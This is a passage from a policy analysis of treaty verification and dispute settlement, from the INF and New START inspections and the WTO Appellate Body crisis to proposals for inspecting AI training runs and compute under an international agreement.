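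Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. The dispute over the number of inspections does not explain all of them, since France and China took no part in the 1963 agreement, and Richards and Zavales doubt that the US Senate would have approved a complete ban even if the two sides had agreed on a number. In July 1965, a paper from the US arms control agency noted that, with better instruments, three inspections could now achieve what had required seven in 1963 (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968)). The US military chiefs replied that a few inspections would make little difference, because nobody would detect the small tests that mattered and so nobody would ask to inspect them. By then the Soviet offer was no longer available. A quota that started at seven and fell as seismology improved might have suited both governments better than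 one fixed number.

### Resident inspectors at Votkinsk and in Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Verifying that neither was building new ones was harder. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked very similar to the SS-20's from the outside. Inspectors who visited only occasionally could not know what left the factory between visits.

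The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the plant and watch its gate day and night for up to 13 years, beginning in July 1988. They could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and look inside eight missile canisters a year. Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned American Pershing II missile.

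Once the inspectors had moved in, they could check a shipment without a suspicion, a vote or a new visa. The Soviets could still obstruct them at the factory gate. In March 1990, during a dispute over an American X-ray machine, the Soviets sent three missiles out without letting the inspectors image them. But the Americans saw the missiles leave and could complain at once, whereas inspectors who are refused a visit usually don't know what they missed. The two governments later agreed on how to use the machine.

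Reciprocity protected both sides, because if the Soviets harassed the Americans at Votkinsk, the United States could do the same to the Soviets in Utah. It also discouraged excessive demands. Early in 1987, Washington wanted the right to inspect almost any suspicious site in the Soviet Union at short notice. When Moscow signaled that it might agree, Washington dropped the demand, partly because American weapons plants would have had to admit Soviet inspectors on the same terms. As a result, the treaty did not include the right to search undeclared sites at short notice.

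START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that took effect in 1994, provided for round-the-clock monitoring by resident inspectors. Its successor, New START, did not. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that resident inspectors were dropped because they were expensive and the two countries trusted each other more by then. Resident inspectors could not have forced Russia to keep cooperating when relations collapsed, but to end the monitoring Russia would have had to expel them, which is more conspicuous than refusing the next inspection visit.

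### The dispute over the 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty had no end date, but its inspections stopped in May 2001, ten years after the last declared missiles were eliminated. After that, each side monitored the other with satellites and other intelligence, and could raise complaints in the Special Verification Commission. The commission was made up of delegations from the parties and had no investigators of its own, no deadline for resolving a complaint, and no way to reach a finding that the accused party rejected.

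In May 2013, the United States told Russia privately that it suspected the Russians of having a banned cruise missile, and in July 2014 it made the accusation public. The commission discussed it in November 2016, at its first meeting in 13 years. Russia complained that the Americans would not give enough detail to identify the missile. The Americans wanted to protect their intelligence sources, and did not publicly name the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said it could not fly 500 kilometres. The commission met again that December but did not resolve the dispute.

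A missile's range is hard to judge from its appearance. According to American intelligence, Russia had tested the 9M729 over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short ones from a mobile launcher, so that no single test revealed the violation. In January 2019, Russia displayed the launcher and the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military officers and gave the range as 480 kilometres. The United States stayed away, arguing correctly that a static display proved nothing about range. Russia had its own unresolved complaint that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, which Washington denied. An exchange of technical visits might have tested both claims, but none took place.

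President Trump had announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, both countries suspended their obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August. By then, more than six years after the first complaint, the commission had produced no finding on the missile.

### New START's inspections and commission

New START took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to the treaty text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and the other eight at sites where a party stored weapons or had converted or destroyed them.

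Inspectors arriving at a missile base received a list of how many warheads each deployed missile carried. They chose one missile, and the hosts opened it so that the inspectors could count its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, a single random inspection would have a 10 per cent chance of finding one, but ten such inspections would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. The quota could therefore deter large-scale cheating without requiring the hosts to open every missile.

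Each country also sent the other updated totals twice a year and reported when weapons moved or changed status. By February 2023, the two had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, almost six a day, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article in an American international law journal. The totals and notifications made the inspections more useful because inspectors could compare them with what they saw.

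The Bilateral Consultative Commission dealt with disputes and practical questions. It had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise, and it decided by consensus. This worked well in cooperative years. In February 2013, for example, the two delegations signed a decision on the number of missile launches for which they would exchange flight data (*Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013)). Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the treaty, called the commission "an all-important mechanism" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

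### How New START's verification stopped

In March 2020, both governments agreed to pause inspections because of the pandemic. The United States decided in June 2022 not to renew the pause, and in August it announced that it would carry out an inspection. Russia responded by withdrawing all its sites from inspection, citing a clause that lets a party "temporarily exempt" facilities in "exceptional cases" (DFNC's *Temporary Measures*).

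*Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) gives Russia's reasons for halting inspections under New START. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western countries closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, and transit countries tightened visa rules for inspectors and flight crews. American inspectors faced no such obstacles travelling to Russia. The ministry also cited Covid, with more than 120,000 new cases a day in the United States. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the American notice had triggered the decision and looked like "an outright provocation", according to JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022).

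The United States answered that its sanctions did not prevent Russian inspections (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*), and later said it had provided visas and transport. It also argued that the exemption clause covered only specific problems at specific sites, and that Russia had named none. The American reading makes more sense, because under Russia's reading either side could cancel every inspection by declaring its whole arsenal exempt. But no third party had the authority to choose between the two readings.

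Russia's demand for equal access was legitimate, but its refusal to hold the meeting that could have met that demand was obstruction. The two governments could have resumed inspections if they had arranged flights and visas that satisfied Russia, and the commission was due to discuss this in Cairo in late November 2022. Russia called off the meeting shortly before it was to begin, and Ryabkov said, "This is not a cancellation, but a postponement" (Arms Control Association). The treaty's protocol required the meeting within 45 days of the requested date, but Russia refused to reschedule it, citing American conduct over the war (Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*).

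The State Department reported in January 2023 that Russia was violating New START. On 21 February, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. His government argued that Washington was trying to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia and that circumstances had changed fundamentally since the treaty was signed in 2010. It also raised concerns about British and French nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover (Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*). Ukrainian drones had struck Russian bomber bases, and Putin's most practical argument was that the West had helped with these attacks, so admitting American inspectors to the bases would be absurd. The attacks could justify postponing a visit to a targeted base, but hardly withholding the totals for the whole arsenal.

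Article XIV of New START lets a party withdraw on three months' notice but does not mention suspension. The United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid, but Russia did not resume providing the information the treaty required.

| Check | What it provided | How it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | A count of the warheads on a chosen missile | Both sides paused them in March 2020; Russia barred them from August 2022 |
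| Commission | A place to settle disputes | It last met in October 2021; Russia then refused to meet |
| Notifications | Movements and changes of status | Russia stopped most of them in February 2023, the United States in June 2023 |
| Half-yearly data | Totals, and warheads at each base | Both sides withheld them from March 2023 |

American officials described their own cuts as proportionate and reversible countermeasures, meant to bring Russia back into compliance. Wasil and colleagues add that the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas in June 2023. None of this changed Russia's policy. Retaliation in kind works if the other side values what it loses, and Russia had already decided that it could do without American data. The United States even voluntarily published its own totals in May 2023 to promote transparency.

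### What satellites could still show

Under Article X, each party had promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, such as satellites, and not to hide weapons from them. These means were the only checks that did not need Russia's day-to-day cooperation. Satellite images can show missile silos, submarines in port and bombers on a runway, but not how many warheads are inside a missile.

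This limitation mattered because Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but said that it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of the year. Russia told Washington that it was keeping to the limits but declined to discuss the concern.

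Militarily, this was a fairly good result. A few warheads above 1,550 change little, and the State Department did not conclude that Russia's violations threatened American security. It acknowledged that inspections and data exchanges would also have left some uncertainty. But without them the United States could not confirm or dismiss its suspicion, and if Russia was complying, it had given up the easiest way to show that it was.

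In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently never replied formally (Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*). The parties had used their only permitted extension in 2021, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead (Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026)).

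Monitoring satellites are still in place, but New START's ban on hiding weapons from them ended when the treaty expired. The expiry also ended a requirement that the US government certify every year that its technical means were good enough to monitor Russia's compliance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress’s Oversight Tools Shouldn’t* urges Congress to restore this kind of oversight through the annual defence bill.

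### No majority and no neutral inspector

New START had only two parties, so neither could outvote the other and suspend its rights, as the members of the chemical weapons organisation could with Syria. It also had no independent staff, so every finding of a violation came from a rival government. Although the protocol set a deadline for commission meetings, nothing happened automatically when Russia missed it. The United States could wait, retaliate or withdraw, but none of these would have returned its inspectors to Russian bases.

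In 1965, the US arms control agency proposed a test ban under which a country could demand an inspection if another did not explain a suspicious event satisfactorily, and could leave the treaty if it did not get one. An innocent country could clear itself by inviting international inspectors. The threat of withdrawal would encourage a country that valued the treaty to cooperate, but a country that wanted to resume testing might be glad to see its rival leave first.

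Two states can agree to create a neutral staff, as MIRI's draft does under its two-member Council. A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks describes a smaller version for the United States and China. Each government would declare large AI training runs in advance, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare computing records with chip inventories and request managed access when they did not match. The two governments would also agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on its consequences. The arrangement would thus have the staff and the consequences that New START lacked. But if joint governance gives each government a veto, either could stall the secretariat as easily as it could stall the staff in MIRI's draft.

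The essay also warns that better analysis can make an AI agreement harder to keep. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centres are, and the other side could store the reports to analyse later with stronger AI. After 1963, better seismographs reduced the number of visits the Americans thought they needed. Better AI might likewise reduce the number of visits needed to data centres, but each visit would also reveal more, so the inspected party could have good reason to offer fewer visits every year.

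## World Trade Organization panels and appeals

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has neutral adjudicators and deadlines with automatic consequences, both of which New START lacked. Its 166 members take disputes over tariffs, subsidies and import bans to panels, usually of three independent experts. Governments designed the system to stop losing parties from obstructing cases, as they could under the earlier system. The new system nevertheless broke down in 2019, at a step that still required consensus.

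### The veto under GATT

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) set the rules for most world trade from 1948 to 1994. Its members created panels and adopted their reports by consensus, so an accused government could block the panel or, later, its report. A blocked report had no legal force. The government could also cause delay by disputing who should sit on the panel. In a European complaint of 1973 about American tax breaks for exporters, the parties took more than two years to agree on the panellists.

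Governments used the veto less than one might expect, since each knew that it might be the complainant next time. The American legal scholar Robert Hudec studied 207 complaints from 1948 to 1989 and found that about nine in ten valid ones ended at least partly in the complainant's favour. But that figure excludes complaints that governments never filed because they expected a veto. Blocking also became more common in the 1980s.

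A 1989 reform gave complainants a nearly automatic right to a panel, though adopting the report still required the loser's consent. Latin American banana exporters won panel reports against European import rules in 1993 and 1994, but the European side blocked the adoption of both.

### Reverse consensus in practice

When the WTO replaced GATT in 1995, its members kept the panels and changed the vote. They now meet as the Dispute Settlement Body, which uses reverse consensus to create panels, adopt reports and authorise retaliation. The losing party can therefore no longer stop any of these alone. (Snapback in the Iran deal reversed the vote in a similar way.)

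Several Latin American countries and the United States brought the banana dispute to the WTO. In September 1997 the members adopted reports against the European Union, which could no longer block them because the WTO used reverse consensus. But the EU was slow to change its import rules, even after the United States retaliated with tariffs in 1999, and the final settlement came only in 2012.

The accused party can still block a panel once. On 24 November 2026, Brazil requested a panel on additional American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on its products, and the United States blocked the request by objecting, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil repeats the request at a later meeting, an American objection alone will not block it. China obtained a panel on Indian support for batteries and electric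 vehicles at its second request in February, according to *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*. The first refusal usually delays the panel by about a month, which both sides can use to negotiate.

The parties also have limited power over who sits on the panel. The WTO's secretariat proposes names, and a party should oppose them only for "compelling reasons". If the two sides have not agreed within 20 days of the panel's creation, either can ask the Director-General to choose, who has ten days to do so. A party that rejects every candidate therefore delays the panel by a few weeks, whereas under MIRI's draft treaty the inspected party could reject inspectors indefinitely.

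This default works only when there is a Director-General, whom the members also appoint by consensus. The post was empty for six months from September 2020, partly because the United States opposed Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the candidate with the most support. The United States dropped its opposition after a change of president, and she took office in March 2021.

### A dispute about nickel, stage by stage

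In November 2019, the European Union complained to the WTO about Indonesia's restrictions on exports of nickel ore, which European steelmakers use. Indonesia wanted companies to process the ore in Indonesia. The case shows how much time the rules allow for each stage of a dispute and how long a stage can take in practice.

| Stage | Time allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Talks before a panel request | At least 60 days | The EU waited almost 14 months |
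| Creation of the panel | By the second meeting on the request | Second meeting, 39 days after the request |
| Choice of panellists | 20 days, then 10 for the Director-General if a party asks | 66 days |
| Report to all members | Nine months from the panel's creation | 21 months |
| Adoption or appeal | 60 days | Indonesia appealed after eight days |
| Ruling on the appeal | 90 days | None in almost four years |
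| Compliance | Usually within 15 months of adoption | Not reached |

If Indonesia had lost its appeal and then failed to comply, the EU could have asked permission to raise tariffs on Indonesian goods by an amount equal to the harm, and reverse consensus would have applied again. Even if everyone keeps to the timetable, about two and a half years can pass between the complaint and the end of the compliance period.

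The deadlines worked best where the rules also set a default outcome. Indonesia could not stop the panel from being established at the second meeting. But nothing happens automatically when a panel takes longer than nine months, as many do. *Trade Justice Delayed Is Trade Justice Denied* (2019) compares the first ten WTO panel reports with the ten most recent and finds that cases had become much slower. It suggests drawing panellists from a standing body, which would save the time spent choosing them.

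The panel ruled for the EU against Indonesia in November 2022. According to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), Indonesia refused EU offers to send the appeal to arbitration, then appealed on 8 December to the Appellate Body, which by then had no members. The EU therefore could not enforce the ruling through the WTO.

### How the Appellate Body lost its judges

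The Appellate Body could uphold, change or reverse a panel's legal findings. It had seven members, who served four-year terms renewable once, and three of them heard each appeal. Negotiators added this stage partly because reverse consensus would make panel reports binding almost automatically, and governments wanted a way to correct a panel's mistakes.

The rules require members to fill vacancies on the Appellate Body as they arise, but by consensus rather than reverse consensus. President Barack Obama's administration blocked the reappointment of some judges, though members later filled those seats. The first Trump administration blocked appointments as terms ran out, and the Biden administration continued the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*.

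Seats on the WTO Appellate Body started to become vacant in June 2017. Two terms expired on 10 December 2019, leaving one judge (*U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear*, 2020). That judge's term ended a year later.

The empty Appellate Body can block a dispute because WTO members cannot consider adopting a panel report while an appeal is pending, and no rule ends an appeal that nobody can hear. Umenze (2021) points out that the rules contain no provision for such a vacancy. A losing party can therefore keep a report without legal effect just by filing an appeal, which trade lawyers call an appeal "into the void". The United States itself filed the first such appeal, eight days after the two terms expired, in a dispute with India over steel duties.

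On 24 November 2026, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, made the 102nd proposal to begin filling the seats. The United States refused, as it had every time before.

Some trade lawyers have suggested filling the seats by majority vote, which the WTO's founding agreement allows in some matters when consensus fails. Members have not tried this. The rules on disputes specifically call for consensus, and a vote might have led the United States to reject the judges' rulings or leave the organisation.

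### The American complaints

The main American complaint is that the Appellate Body overreached. In November 2026, the United States said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 of the body departing from WTO agreements by creating new rights and obligations. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) argued in July 2025 that limits on the judges protect American sovereignty by keeping out rules that Congress has not approved.

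Much of the anger concerned a method of calculating anti-dumping duties called "zeroing". Suppose a foreign company sells two equal shipments in the United States, one for $10 less than its home price and the other for $10 more. On average, it is not selling below its home price. An authority that uses zeroing counts the first difference as $10 and the second as $0 instead of −$10, and finds an average dumping margin of $5. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this. The United States replied that negotiators had never agreed to ban the method, and that the anti-dumping agreement requires judges to accept any permissible reading of its text. The body's defenders answered that the same agreement requires a "fair comparison" of prices, and that someone had to decide what that meant.

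A related complaint concerns precedent. Formally, a ruling binds only the parties to that dispute, but in 2008 the Appellate Body wrote that panels should follow its earlier interpretations unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. The United States objected that this let seven judges make law for all members. Defenders usually reply that traders need predictable rules, and that a panel should not call a measure legal one year and illegal the next without explaining why. Both positions are reasonable, but precedent makes an overreaching judgment more harmful because the error carries into later cases.

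The complaint about deadlines is the easiest to accept. Under the rules, an appeal may "in no case" exceed 90 days, yet from 2011 the Appellate Body often took longer without the parties' consent. Its defenders pointed to larger cases and too few staff, and later to the vacancies. These problems explain the delays, but the judges had no power to change the limit.

Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists three further complaints:

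- Judges continued to serve on appeals after their terms had ended. The body's own procedures allowed this so that a new team would not have to start again. The United States said that only the members could decide who was a judge.
- They gave opinions on questions that the dispute did not require them to answer. Defenders reply that the rules told the body to address every issue the parties raised on appeal.
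- They reviewed panels' readings of national laws, which the United States considers questions of fact and therefore outside an appeal. But whether a law breaks a trade agreement often depends on what the law means, so a panel's misreading could decide the case.

Reverse consensus had made these disagreements harder to settle. Under GATT, a government could block a report it thought wrong. After 1995 the members adopted such reports almost automatically, and correcting an interpretation required a three-quarters vote. Appointments were the only step where one dissatisfied government still had much influence, which helps explain why the United States blocked them.

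The refusal has nevertheless become hard to defend as an attempt to improve the rulings. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a decision that reaffirmed the 90-day limit, stated that rulings were not binding precedents and restricted judges' service after their terms ended. The United States rejected it, saying members first had to understand why the judges had ignored the existing rules. When asked what would restore the body, American officials tended to turn to broader issues, according to IISD's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*. Walker's text might not have restrained the judges enough, but it would have let appeals continue under narrower rules. Nearly seven years without appeals have not corrected any of the old rulings.

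The United States also benefits directly from blocking appointments to the Appellate Body. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the United States blocked the 95th proposal to fill the body's seats and, at the same time, appealed a panel ruling in China's favor on American clean-energy tax credits. The South Centre (2026), a think tank of developing countries, took the case as evidence that members demanding new limits on others' subsidies can keep their own prohibited subsidies without meaningful consequence.

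### How many rulings are in the void

Jorge Castro, director of the WTO's legal affairs division, said in September 2026 that there had been 25 appeals into the void, including four in the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Other totals are higher because they include appeals that were already pending when the Appellate Body closed. On that broader basis, the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) counted pending appeals in 25 disputes at the end of 2022.

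At first, most losing parties appealed. From 2020 to 2022, parties appealed 18 of the 22 panel reports in disputes that the interim appeal arrangement did not cover, according to Pahis's *Appeals after the Appellate Body*. Pahis also explains that losing governments profit from delay because WTO remedies apply only to the future, and a complainant cannot get permission to retaliate until the appeals process has finished. If an illegal tariff brings a government $100 million a year and the case takes four years too long, the government keeps an additional $400 million.

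The number of complaints has also fallen. The nickel case of November 2019 was the 592nd since 1995, or about 24 a year. Members have brought only 55 since the body closed, or about eight a year, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Bown and Mavroidis (2024), in *Things Have Changed*, found that 2022 had the fewest new disputes in the WTO's history and think the void must have discouraged complainants. Another reason is probably that governments have been answering tariffs with their own tariffs without going to a panel.

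Okonjo-Iweala calls it a myth that the system does not function. She is partly right, because many governments still accept rulings against them. In the two years to March 2026, members adopted panel reports in five disputes without an appeal, and the parties resolved eight others themselves, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*.

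But the lack of a working Appellate Body affects some of these negotiations. India and Taiwan have repeatedly asked members to postpone adopting an April 2023 panel report in their dispute, most recently until October 2026, according to *Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage* (Kanth, 2026). In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), USTR supported the postponement because it preserved both parties' rights while they talked. Both parties agreed to the delay, so it is not obstruction. Still, the winner has little reason to insist on adoption when the loser can respond with an appeal that nobody will hear.

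The EU and Britain have changed their laws to allow countermeasures when a losing party appeals into the void, according to the law firm Freshfields. The EU can restrict trade in services and intellectual property rights as well as raise tariffs. In July 2023 it began consulting companies about using these powers against Indonesia in a dispute over nickel. Such laws make it riskier to appeal into the void, but a small country gains little by threatening to close its market to a large one. The laws also let a complainant punish a government on the basis of a panel report that no appeal judge has checked.

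### The interim appeal arrangement

In 2020, a group of members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), using an existing WTO rule that lets parties agree to arbitration. Cambodia's accession in September 2026 brought the MPIA to 62 WTO members, which account for 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The participants include the EU and its member states, China, Japan, Britain and Brazil.

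WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA* describes the appeal procedure. When a dispute between two participants reaches a panel, they sign an agreement on appeals for that case. Before the panel's report goes to all members, a party that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend its work. The panel must agree, which keeps the case out of the ordinary appeals process. Either party then has 20 days to file an appeal. Three arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, have 90 days from the filing to rule. The parties have already promised to accept the award, so it needs no vote.

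When parties agree to arbitration before the panel rules, they are much less tempted to obstruct, because neither knows yet whether it will want to. Indonesia, by contrast, was free to refuse arbitration after the panel ruled against it.

The participants choose the pool of arbitrators by consensus, so any one of them could in principle block new appointments. The consensus rule has been less dangerous here than at the Appellate Body. The first ten arbitrators remained available for almost five years, until a partly new pool took over in June 2025.

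Arbitrators have decided only two appeals under the arrangement. In the first, in 2022, they largely upheld the EU's complaint about Colombian duties on frozen fries. In the second, in 2025, they reversed parts of the panel's ruling in an EU case against China about patents. That reversal is a good argument for keeping an appeal stage. Members are discussing the simpler repair of making panel reports final, but that would have left the panel's errors in the patent case uncorrected.

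Okonjo-Iweala argues that the number of appeals is a poor measure of success, because participants also promise not to appeal into the void against one another. Costa Rica, for example, accepted a ruling for Mexico on avocados without appealing. A study by Krzysztof Pelc, which WTO Plurilaterals summarises, found that participants have imposed fewer trade barriers on one another. The arrangement may be part of the reason, but governments that volunteer for binding appeals were probably already more inclined to follow the rules.

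The WTO's interim appeal arrangement cannot bind a government that stays out. The United States, India and Indonesia have not joined, so China could not use it to enforce the ruling on American tax credits. A government outside the arrangement can still accept arbitration for a single case, as Turkey did in a dispute with the EU over medicines in 2022, but one that wants to delay will decline.

### What an AI review panel could borrow

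The WTO's rule on appointing panellists would be easy to copy in an AI agreement that uses a panel of experts to decide whether a training run has broken the limit. If the two sides had not agreed on the experts within, say, two days, an official they had chosen in advance would name them. The agreement would also need a deputy who takes over automatically if that official's post is empty. Appeal judges could stay in office until their successors arrive, which would prevent a government from leaving the appeals body without judges by blocking appointments. Sitting judges would then have less reason to heed complaints about overreach, so members would need another way to correct the judges' interpretations, perhaps by a large-majority vote.

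Reverse consensus is harder to transfer to an AI agreement. In the WTO, which has 166 members, it stops any single member from vetoing a complaint, and the judges protect the accused from a weak case. In a council of only the United States and China, either could push through any request by itself, so the accused would depend almost entirely on the panel's fairness.

WTO panels also rely on evidence that is much easier to obtain. Indonesia's nickel policy was in published regulations, while an AI panel would need records from inside a data centre, which the inspected party might withhold. In a 1999 dispute about Canadian aircraft subsidies, the Appellate Body confirmed that a panel may draw adverse inferences when a party refuses to provide information. An AI panel could do the same, but the power would need limits because a company may have good reasons to protect its designs. The panel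 could first offer managed access and draw the inference only if the company refused that too.

A panel for AI disputes would need a much faster timetable than the WTO's. Trade disputes are mostly about money, and a government can endure an illegal tariff for several years, even though its exporters may not recover their losses. The WTO has no procedure for suspending a disputed measure while a case is pending. In the 90 days allowed for a WTO appeal, 10,000 H100s running at the speed assumed for the warehouse in MIRI's example could do about 31 times the training that the draft permits. The panel would therefore need the power to stop a training run before hearing the full case.

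A stop order would hurt an innocent owner, but a short appeal would limit the loss. At the earlier estimate of $6.5 million a month for idle chips, a three-week appeal would cost the owner of that site about $4.5 million. The parties could agree in advance to reimburse an owner who wins, and to let the panel's order stand if the appeal judges miss their deadline.

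## Proposals for AI verification that does not wait for cooperation

An order to stop a training run helps only if somebody has already brought a case and the owner of the chips obeys. Several recent proposals try to avoid relying on either, so that a party gains nothing by stalling. Inspections would start automatically, inspectors would stay on site permanently, several kinds of monitoring would run at once, or chips would stop working unless their licence was renewed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches, and three include licences built into firmware, the basic software that controls a chip.

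### Automatic triggers

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement should not depend on states being willing to accuse each other. They propose a Global AI Monitoring Network that would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with automatic readings that operators volunteer. An anomaly would trigger an on-site inspection. States could still request inspections, and the largest facilities would receive routine visits.

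AMC Insights (2026), a series from the same Uppsala centre, lists automatic inspection as one of the features that determine whether a treaty can credibly deter cheating. In the example of the undeclared Chinese warehouse, the local grid operator could hardly miss the 7 megawatts that the chips draw. If that reading automatically triggered an inspection, China could not block it by withholding a vote.

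Most of the necessary instruments exist, since grid operators already meter electricity and customs offices record shipments. The difficulty is deciding which readings are suspicious, and the Uppsala proposal leaves this open. Suppose the network monitors 1,000 sites, and each innocent site has a 1 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm in any month. Inspectors would make about 10 needless visits a month. If two sites were cheating and the network had an 80 per cent chance of detecting each one in a given month, there would be on average 1.6 real alarms for every 10 false ones, and about six in seven inspections would find nothing.

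These false alarms would strain a small inspectorate. If each visit took ten people two weeks, including travel and the report, they would occupy nearly 50 inspectors full time, about half the number the OPCW employs. A country with 300 of these sites could expect 36 needless inspections a year, well above the cap of 20 in MIRI's draft.

The network could wait for two signals before sending anyone. If the signals were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall to 0.01 per cent, or one needless visit every ten months, while the chance of catching a cheat in a given month would fall from 80 to 64 per cent. But the signals often move together. When a company launches a popular product, its electricity use and cloud traffic rise in the same week.

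An automatic trigger removes only the vote to authorise an inspection, so the inspected party can still reject the team or delay its visas. It can also interfere with the trigger itself. A party can stop providing voluntary readings at any time, and a government that controls the grid can send its data late, unless the agreement counts missing data as an anomaly. A party could also raise a site's power use slowly until a forbidden run looked normal, or stage harmless anomalies until other members grew tired of them and wanted a less sensitive trigger. If changing the threshold requires consensus, any member can veto a correction to a trigger that misses too much.

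The network would also reveal little about unknown sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The research group Epoch AI, which was looking only for large facilities, had located the buildings that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It had traced 78 per cent of the chips to the companies that own them, but inspectors cannot work out from an owner's name which building to watch. Nuclear inspectors also had trouble finding unknown sites. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), early IAEA safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, though in each case the state abandoned its weapons programme or others discovered it before it produced a weapon.

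### Inspectors stationed in laboratories

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes putting inspectors inside the companies from the start. Under this "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work at the other country's leading AI companies, with read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could also question employees, walk through the data centres and use AI agents to search the records.

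A check would need no new vote or visa, as was the case for the American inspectors who lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. Governments would send the inspectors, unlike in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI chose which evaluators to admit.

Inspectors with this much access could check rules that cannot be checked by counting chips. For example, an agreement might limit how long AI agents may do AI research without human supervision. A power meter outside the building would not reveal a violation, because its reading would be the same whether or not a person was supervising. The inspectors would list the jobs that use the most computing power, find out which are research, and check the logs to see how long the agents had worked unsupervised.

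The main attraction of on-site inspection is that it needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Stationing inspectors permanently reduces the gaps between visits but needs even more labour. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a domestic precedent, the full-time resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at nuclear power plants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues more broadly that physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that is not ready.

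Good inspectors would be hard to keep. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A company could weaken the inspectorate by offering its best people jobs, which would break no rule unless the agreement banned inspectors from taking such jobs for some years after leaving.

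The inspectors would also have far more to read than they could manage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that an AI system screen all code at high-risk organisations and report only what bears on compliance. But the inspectors would have to check that the system screened all the relevant code and that nobody had manipulated the system.

A company that wanted to cheat would probably keep the forbidden project off the monitored systems, in a separate office with a few trusted staff. Interviews might not expose it. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can usually arrange for the people who know about a violation to be loyal or unavailable. AI Frontiers relies on chip accounting here. A secret project needs chips, so inspectors would compare manufacturers' production and sales records with the chips in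 declared projects. This seems sound for new chips, but less so for the many already in unknown hands.

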